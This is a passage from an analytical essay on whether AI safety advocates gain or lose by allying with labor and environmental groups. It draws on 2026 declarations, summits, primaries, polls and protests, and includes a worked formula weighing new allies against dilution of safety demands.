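The Communications Workers of America and UNI, which have done the most work on data workers and moderators, did not sign. Neither did the building trades federation or Food & Water Watch. We can't tell from a list of signatures why an organization didn't sign. The Communications Workers may have wanted the text to cover data work, disliked appearing beside Bannon, or rejected the ban on superintelligence. They may also have left the matter to the AFL-CIO, to which they belong, or not been asked.

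The length of the list is also a poor measure of the coalition's strength. It has several duplicates and includes a travel agency and a German research network on extraterrestrial intelligence. Endorsers support only "the spirit" of the principles, and one of them, the Project Liberty Institute, added that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Signing a text like this does not commit a union to spending money or lobbyists' time on a bill.

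The organizers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 percent wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until developers prove it safe. These results deserve some caution because the poll is an advocacy group's own and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a principle. The declaration itself hasn't produced any law, so it is evidence that a wide coalition can form, but not that such a coalition wins safety policy.

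### From Bletchley to Paris

The first of the international AI summits was about catastrophic risk and angered unions. Fifteen months later, the agenda was broader and safety was no longer central. Critics of narrow AI safety sometimes point to this sequence, but it does not by itself show that the narrow agenda caused safety's decline.

Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, more than a hundred unions, charities and experts wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity and complaining that it shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, organized the letter with two digital rights groups. The letter is good evidence for the first two steps of the objection, because the signatories noticed a narrow agenda and took it as disregard.

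But the harms they complained about were mostly behavior harms. Their examples were people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled when applying for a loan. They also objected to large companies' influence and everyone else's small role. A session on data workers' pay would have addressed little of this, much less than seats for the unions and a session on automated management.

The organizers of the Paris summit in February 2025 replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action" and widened the agenda to include work, culture, public-interest AI and the environment. About 60 countries supported a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign it. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Several safety researchers left disappointed because the meeting had done little about the risks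 raised at the Bletchley summit.

Governments' interests are enough to explain most of this change without the unions' letter. France has a leading AI company, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear power to offer data centers. During the summit, President Emmanuel Macron promoted 109 billion euros of planned private investment in AI. France had already joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act in November 2023, the same month as Bletchley. In the United States, an administration that saw safety rules as a threat to the country's lead had replaced one that supported them.

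If anger at Bletchley's narrow agenda had been the main cause of the change, we would expect its critics to have gained the most. They got more sessions and a statement, but no binding rules on automated firing. Investors in data centers arguably did better. The environmental theme coexisted easily with a campaign to build more data centers.

Bletchley's narrow coalition may still have made it easier for other governments to shift the summits away from safety. If unions and poorer countries had been given a stake in safety work, more people would have defended it when the host changed. To test this, a researcher could interview the French officials who drafted the Paris agenda and look for complaints about Bletchley in their planning documents. If those complaints came up only after the officials had chosen investment as the main theme, they were probably a justification for that choice rather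 than a cause of it.

The wider agenda at the Paris summit also didn't protect safety policy. The host of a broad meeting decides which parts get attention, and an added cause can serve people who want less regulation.

### Rival candidates in 2026

Elections test alliances more severely than declarations do, because money spent to help one candidate hurts another. The North Carolina primary of March 2026 is still the clearest conflict between AI safety money and the labor left. Valerie Foushee, backed by a safety-aligned political committee, narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed.

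The contest doesn't show that production harms divided the two sides. Foushee and Allam had already run against each other in 2022, before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. A committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist since convicted of fraud, spent heavily to help Foushee in that race. In 2026 Anthropic put $20 million into the political network behind the new committee. People on the left who distrust wealthy outsiders in Democratic primaries would have had reason to object regardless of the donors' views on data workers.

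A safety group might also have been right to back Foushee by its own standards. A sitting member of Congress can introduce a bill at once, and a group that supports only candidates the labor left likes would lose much of its influence with everyone else. But people who campaigned for Allam may be less willing to help safety groups after one paid for the other side's advertisements.

The general election in November added little evidence on this dispute because the district is so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively decides the seat. The strongest results on AI that month came from local votes to limit data centers, in which safety groups had no obvious part. Support from those voters could help a safety bill, but no ballot has yet included both data center limits and a safety measure.

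Events around the primary also show that one quarrel is weak evidence about the whole relationship. The day after Foushee and Allam's primary, the Future of Life Institute announced that unions had joined its declaration. Three weeks later, Sanders introduced a data center moratorium, citing human survival as one reason.

### Whether leaving out production harms kept anyone away

In most of these cases, groups joined AI safety advocates over jobs, performers' rights, children or the powers of the states. Production harms weren't among the main demands, though they played a minor part in the Senate fight. This pattern suggests that broad coalitions help on prominent issues, as Junk found, but that safety groups can often build them by taking up other behavior harms, without addressing production harms.

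However, safety groups almost never include production harms in their demands, so there is little evidence of what happens when they do. Even coalitions that did well without such demands might have done better with them. The unions that signed the declaration might have committed money to it if it had included data workers, and the environmental groups that stayed away might have signed.

There are also too few laws to detect a modest effect. Suppose a large union federation's support raises the chance that a governor signs a safety bill from 40 to 45 percent. That would produce an average of one additional law for every 20 such bills, and so far there have been only a few. The federation could be worth having as an ally even though nobody could identify which law its support had won.

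A more practical approach is to ask the organizations that declined to endorse the Future of Life Institute's declaration why they declined. The institute presumably knows which organizations it invited and which said no. A researcher could begin with an open question, and could also ask those that signed what they would have wanted to add. If several unions or environmental groups mention data work or data centers without prompting, and say they would have signed or contributed staff had the text covered these issues, then the exclusion measurably reduced support for the declaration. If they mention Bannon, superintelligence or a lack of time instead, it probably didn't.

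California offers a second test because its legislative staff list the organizations that write in for or against each bill. A researcher could compare the labor and environmental groups that supported safety bills with those that supported bills on deepfakes, hiring software or automated management. If a group regularly supports other AI bills but never safety bills, something about the safety bills or their sponsors may be deterring it. The next safety bill could then include a short provision on decent terms for the workers who test and filter models, and its sponsors could easily check whether any of the missing groups wrote in.

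## What a wider scope would cost, and the options short of it

Adding a provision on data workers to a safety bill might win a union's support but lose the votes of a few Republicans. The fifth step of the objection is that advocates would gain more than they lose from a wider scope. Some advocates think they would lose more, including control over what their movement stands for.

### The case against a popular movement

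In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht urged safety groups and their donors to stay out of mass politics. He thinks arguments about AI escaping control are too complicated to draw enough people into a movement, so organizers would have to recruit people through their worries about jobs, inequality and the environment. His essay is therefore relevant to production harms, although it doesn't discuss data workers.

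He first argues that safety demands change quickly. People join a movement for a specific demand and often feel betrayed when its leaders drop it, but useful AI policy depends on how companies build their systems, which keeps changing. If thousands of people had marched for a pause at the level of GPT-4, he argues, their demand would be unworkable today. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives around one goal, but nobody could redirect their support to another cause afterward. The demands that safety groups make, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, seem to him too small to rally anyone.

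Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see from the number of deaths whether they were succeeding. Some apparent victories for AI safety could even make things worse, for example if a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

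A movement without a stable demand or visible progress is easy for other causes to take over. Leicht expects members to drift toward bias, inequality or the environment, which are easier to explain and campaign on. Politicians could then satisfy people who want AI regulation with a popular law that does nothing about dangerous models.

Finally, he thinks the movement's excesses would discredit expert advocates. Few people know the field well enough to tell a policy institute from a group of angry protesters, especially if the same donors fund both. Organizing could also weaken existing public support. In his view, senators voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws because public opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had organized the calls to senators, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the callers as hired.

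Later evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Campaigners now have a rough counterpart to road deaths, since the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 incidents of harm or near harm in 2026 by mid-October, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). But the number could rise simply because more people use AI and report problems, and it is little help in judging the risk of extinction. The evidence on takeovers is mixed. Some data center campaigners have adopted the demand for a ban on superintelligence, which is the reverse of what Leicht feared. But the popularity of local data center bans, which probably do little to slow the most advanced models, is closer to what he predicted.

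Leicht favors narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and he suggests similar groups for labor or for artists concerned about copyright. An association of data workers would fit this description well. He objects to putting every cause into one movement, but that objection is much weaker when a safety institute supports a data workers' group on a particular bill.

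### The case for organized allies

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the spring of 2026, presents the opposing view. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part. He thinks the organized groups that take part will shape the law, and that legislators will ignore safety advocates who have no such groups behind them.

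McCoy's argument is about power. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. A few hundred researchers can't match that money, but unions, parents and residents have votes. McCoy also thinks the people AI harms most should be at the center of a campaign, because they will fight hardest. Transformer counts content moderators in Nairobi among the people AI safety barely represents.

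John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination." He would approach parents worried about chatbots and towns worried about data centers, then explain why the same companies are dangerous in other ways. He tells advocates who refuse to do this that their current strategy has left them stuck.

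Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law. Voters who cared about these policies might have made them harder to undo, but nobody has shown this, and Sherman and McCoy can't yet point to a safety law that a popular movement won.

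Much of the disagreement is about how much safety advocates have to lose. Leicht believes they have expert credibility and public sympathy, which a clumsy campaign could destroy. Sherman believes they are making no progress, in which case almost any new ally is worth the risk. Neither man's argument depends much on the harms of producing AI. Sherman mentions data centers as one of several ways to reach people, and the unions and parents he wants could also join out of concern for jobs or children.

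### The risk of becoming a partisan cause

When voters come to see a cause as belonging to one party, people in the other party often reject it for that reason alone. This is called partisan coding. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, told Transformer that it had happened to climate change and that AI safety must avoid it "at all costs."

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, raised the same worry about Senator Sanders's bill. The writer supported an international ban on superintelligence and shared Sanders's fears about extinction and jobs. But the writer argued that most people associate data centers with water and electricity, so they would see the bill as an environmental measure whatever its text said. The industry's allies could then describe every later attempt to control computing power as left-wing environmentalism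 presented as safety. The writer hoped the bill would fail after making politicians take a pause seriously.

This fear can be checked against several polls from 2026. The table below uses the Georgia survey in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution and three others: a Quinnipiac University poll reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026); an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*; and a June poll of registered voters from Narrative Strategies.

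| Percentage who ... | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose an AI data center in their community | 85 | 55 | WSHU |
| Oppose more data centers in Georgia | 79 | 47 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Want government to regulate AI more, in Georgia | 82 | 61 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| See a high risk of human extinction from AI | 40 | 24 | The Pulse of NH |
| Worry about job losses or changes in how people earn a living | 50 | 47 | Narrative Strategies |
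| Worry about humans losing control of powerful AI | 44 | 50 | Narrative Strategies |

The two Georgia questions make the best comparison because the same people answered both. The parties were 21 points apart on regulation and 32 on data centers. A safety group that added data center limits to its demands would be taking on a more partisan issue, but nearly half of Georgia's Republicans opposed more data centers. A narrow scope doesn't guarantee support from both parties either. Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats about losing control of AI but much less likely to see a high risk of extinction. The way advocates describe the catastrophe may therefore affect bipartisan support as much as whether they mention data centers' water use.

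A national survey from October suggests that labor is a politically safer issue than the environment. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, while Democrats care more than Republicans about limiting environmental harm. But the question about workers concerned the country's own workforce, so the answers might predict support for Americans who rate chatbot replies but don't show what Republicans would think of a demand on behalf of Kenyan workers.

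Politicians divide less neatly than voters. In August 2026, none of the nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates Axios contacted embraced Sanders's call to halt AI development, and about half didn't respond (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). The Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania supported a pause on new data centers. Ambitious politicians thus found a halt to AI development, the purer safety demand, harder to accept than a halt to data center construction.

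Data centers may have become a more partisan issue during the year. In March, a vice president at MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was "no clear partisan divide" on them. By October, Common Dreams described the issue as a gift to Democrats. City Journal's *Inside the Left’s Anti-Data Center Movement* tells conservative readers that left-wing activists use data centers to recruit ordinary Americans. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove the issue changed anyone's vote, but Democrats now have a reason to claim it as theirs.

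One reader of Transformer concluded that safety advocates should approach the populist right in its own language rather than join a "broader lefty-activist omnicause." Advocates can follow that advice and still address the harms of producing AI. For example, they can agree with a conservative who resents paying for a technology company's power lines without mentioning climate change.

### People who might leave

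A march in London on February 28, 2026, is a rare chance to see how existing supporters react to new allies. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does, and several smaller organizations. The narrow official demand was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly say they would support a pause in developing advanced systems (PauseAI, 2026).

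Phil Hazelden, the programmer who disliked the march's left-wing tone, gives his reasons in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026). One speaker attacked monopolies, and another complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centers, which Hazelden didn't think was bad. He also resented a chant that told "techbros" to go back to the basement. He still thinks well of PauseAI and might attend another of its protests, but probably not one it organizes with a group he dislikes.

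He also saw some dilution of the concern about extinction. After the march, participants discussed their concerns about AI in small groups. Three of the six people at his table mostly feared extinction, so he thought it deserved about half of the table's report to the room. Instead, it was the first item in a long list, both in that report and in the summary of all the tables.

The march still drew many more people than PauseAI could attract alone. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people attended at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. One participant guessed from the sign-ups that three people came through Pull the Plug for every one who came through PauseAI. If so, about 75 of the 300 came through PauseAI. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to Hazelden that the "dilution cost was low," and *One year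 of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success of coalition building. Both judgments come from people who worked on the campaign, so they aren't neutral.

The new allies' reactions also differed. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer for the climate group, praises the march and repeats its call for a pause. But another marcher, sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, thought the speeches about superintelligence advertised the technology and were a terrible basis for a popular campaign. Combining the two causes in one protest may therefore put off people from both.

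Counting marchers also misses that some people can contribute more than others. If an engineer at an AI company stops sharing what she knows, or a donor stops paying for a policy team, the loss could outweigh a hundred new marchers. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, fears that allies who understand AI poorly would overwhelm the people who know the subject, citing data center water use as an example. Masley has a similar worry, that bad arguments attract people who don't mind them. But some of Transformer's readers say that safety organizations already drive away capable newcomers who don't share their belief in doom. Nobody has counted the people who leave for either reason.

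### Extremists and suspected motives

A radical flank is the most confrontational part of a movement, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gives Insulate Britain as an example of one that helped. The group blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked its methods. But her organization concluded from its research that the protests drew attention to the subject, which let more moderate groups win policy changes. Violence can instead damage the whole movement's reputation. Leicht accepts that a radical flank sometimes helps, but only when the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, and he doubts the public could do that in AI safety.

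Opposition to data centers and fear of extinction have both been linked to violence. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilor who had backed a data center project, and left a note that read "No data centers." The same month, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Careless words can also embarrass an expert organization. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and dropped him a little over two weeks later, when recordings surfaced in which he had said that burning down the labs was the proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording.

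The firebombing and Sherman's remark both appear to have come from fear of extinction, the main concern of the narrow agenda. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, even if the movement includes no environmental campaigners. A wide scope would bring in more people whom no organizer controls, and the Indianapolis shooting suggests that a few opponents of data centers are dangerous too. But this is mainly a risk of mass protest, and a policy institute can ask legislators to protect data workers from retaliation without organizing protests.

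Late converts also face suspicion about their motives. Humans First, McCoy's group, planned a national day of protest against data centers for July 18, 2026, with prominent conservatives as its public face. According to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*, the investor Marc Andreessen spread a claim that week that the group was secretly socialist. The claim cited an article that accused effective altruists of infiltrating the right. Either accusation lets a reader dismiss the protest without considering its complaints. Critics on the left could make a similar charge if a safety group suddenly took an interest in data workers.

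Advocates can't avoid such attacks entirely by keeping a narrow scope, since Andreessen has also called warnings about AI "propaganda" paid for by hidden donors. A long record of concern about an issue helps more. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, a critic of the moratorium bill accepts that Sanders's talk of existential danger is sincere and recalls that he wrote to President Reagan about nuclear war in 1982. Few safety groups have a comparable record on labor or pollution. They could start one cheaply by publishing what they pay the people who label data for their own experiments, and by raising that pay if it is too low.

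### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show how these costs and gains trade off. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance of winning a policy with a narrow scope, g the increase in that chance from new allies, l the decrease from supporters who leave, and q the share of the policy's catastrophic-risk content that survives when advocates widen the agenda. If the value of a policy is proportional to the content that survives, widening pays when:

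(p + g − l) × q > p

Suppose a narrow campaign has a 20 percent chance of success, and widening it would add 10 points through new allies and subtract 4 through departures. The wide campaign then has a 26 percent chance of winning something, but it achieves more for safety on average only if more than about 77 percent (0.20 / 0.26) of the safety provisions survive. If legislators trade away a quarter of them to make room for labor and environmental provisions, the wide campaign achieves slightly less for safety on average, even though it is more likely to win.

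Now suppose the group only acknowledges production harms, saying that they are real and that others are right to work on them, without adding to its demands. This attracts fewer allies, so let g be 0.03, l be 0.01 and q be 0.99. The result is 0.22 × 0.99, or about 0.218, slightly better than the 0.20 from saying nothing. Full inclusion now has to beat 0.218 instead of 0.20, which it does only if its q is above about 0.84.

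How much dilution a campaign should accept depends heavily on its starting chance of success. With the same net gain of 6 points, a campaign with a 5 percent chance breaks even if it keeps about 45 percent of its content (q is about 0.45), while one with a 60 percent chance must keep about 91 percent. This explains much of the disagreement between Leicht and Sherman, since someone who thinks the narrow strategy is failing should accept far more dilution than someone who thinks it has a good chance. If departures lower the chance of success by more than new allies raise it, widening the scope isn't worthwhile at any starting chance.

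Nobody has measured g, l or q for an AI safety bill, and p is a guess from a handful of cases. The climate experiments described earlier give hints about g and l, but they tested voters' opinions rather than legislators' votes. It is also unclear where to measure q. In London the official demand remained entirely about the pause, but extinction was only a small part of the discussion afterward. Sanders's bill has the same ambiguity. Its findings open with catastrophic risk, but a writer for Asterisk pointed out in a reply to readers that Sanders's public message led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. A legislator who amends the bill may respond more to what voters heard than to the findings.

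Narrow bills lose content too. New York cut the RAISE Act's fines by 90 percent, although the bill had no provisions on production harms that could have displaced them. So the q in the formula should compare a wide bill with what would have survived in a narrow one, not with the first draft.

Researchers could narrow down these quantities before anyone puts a real bill at risk. They could write two versions of a model-testing bill that differ only in a provision on data workers, then ask former legislative staff from both parties how likely each version is to pass and which sections negotiators would drop first. The staff's estimates may be poor, but they would be better than made-up numbers.

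### Four options

Advocates have at least four options, and only full inclusion requires them to campaign on production harms in general. The entries in the table are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Option | Likely new allies | Likely losses | Dilution | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | People who notice the omission and resent it | None | None |
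| Acknowledgment without work | Some ethics researchers and worried members of the public | Very few | Very small | A few hours |
| Joint demands | Groups that need the same rule | Some company contacts, perhaps some building trades unions | Small | Weeks for each rule |
| Full inclusion | Environmental groups, some unions | Building trades unions, many Republicans | Possibly large | A large share of a small group's time |

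Michaël Trazzi stayed close to silent on the harms of producing AI when he organized the March 2026 protest against the AI race in San Francisco. He told Understanding AI that he hadn't tried to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. He wanted a demand that staff and leaders at AI companies could support, so he asked each company to commit to a pause if all the others did the same. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier American safety protests. Some speakers talked about teenagers and chatbots, but the demand had nothing to do with production. Silence suits a campaign like this one, whose audience is a few thousand engineers, but it works less well once a reporter asks about water and the spokesperson has to answer.

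At the London march, the head of PauseAI, Maxime Fournes, came close to acknowledging other concerns without committing to work on them. He told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including ethics, labor and art, and had all concluded that AI should slow down, but he didn't promise to campaign on those concerns. PauseAI US similarly welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposals. Neither example is perfect, because Fournes probably meant jobs rather than the work of producing AI when he mentioned labor, and he didn't mention pollution. Acknowledgment will also rarely win an organization's active help. Data workers' groups credit allies who gave them months of legal advice and mentoring, which is worth much more to them than a sentence in a speech.

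Joint demands are rules that serve both AI safety and efforts to reduce the labor and environmental harms of producing AI. A law could require developers to disclose where they train their largest models, how much power and water each site uses, and which contractors supply their labels and ratings. Regulators need the locations to know who is training what. Residents want to hear about a project before their county agrees to it, and unions could use the list of contractors to find workers isolated by nondisclosure agreements. Residents need the information to be public, but regulators can work from a confidential file, which might be safer if publication would help saboteurs or foreign spies. Building trades unions might also object if early disclosure helped opponents stop projects.

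Whistleblower protection has fewer such conflicts. People paid to rate and attack models often see dangerous replies before the public does, and many of them work for contractors. Suppose one of them gets a chatbot to give usable instructions for a nerve agent and her supervisor ignores it. If the law protects only the developer's employees, she risks her job by telling a regulator. A law that also covered contractors' workers would help safety advocates learn about such failures. A few more words in the law would also protect her when she reports unpaid hours or the lack of psychological support. California's SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns, so advocates in other states could begin with its text. But a state law would probably do little for a labeler in Nairobi unless it also bound American companies in their dealings with foreign contractors.

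Leicht is probably right that nobody will march for rules like these, but that matters less if the allies are a union's lawyers and lobbyists rather than a crowd. In the worked example, a joint demand that kept 97 percent of the safety content would beat acknowledgment if it brought a net gain of only about 2.5 percentage points in the chance of success. The closest real case is again the London march, where a single demand served two groups. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against British data centers that same weekend, supported it. A pause in training would reduce the need for new data centers but do nothing for data workers.

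Sanders's moratorium bill comes closest to full inclusion, though it covers data centers and jobs rather than the conditions of data workers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* notes that its export rules would, for now, stop all foreign sales of AI chips, since no other country meets the bill's conditions. Each of the bill's requirements gives some people a reason to support it and others a reason to oppose it. Understanding AI quotes a forecaster who gave the bill a "less than zero" chance of passing, though the midterms have since improved its prospects a little. If widening a bill adds opponents faster than allies, it can do worse than a narrow one, even with its provisions on catastrophic risk intact.
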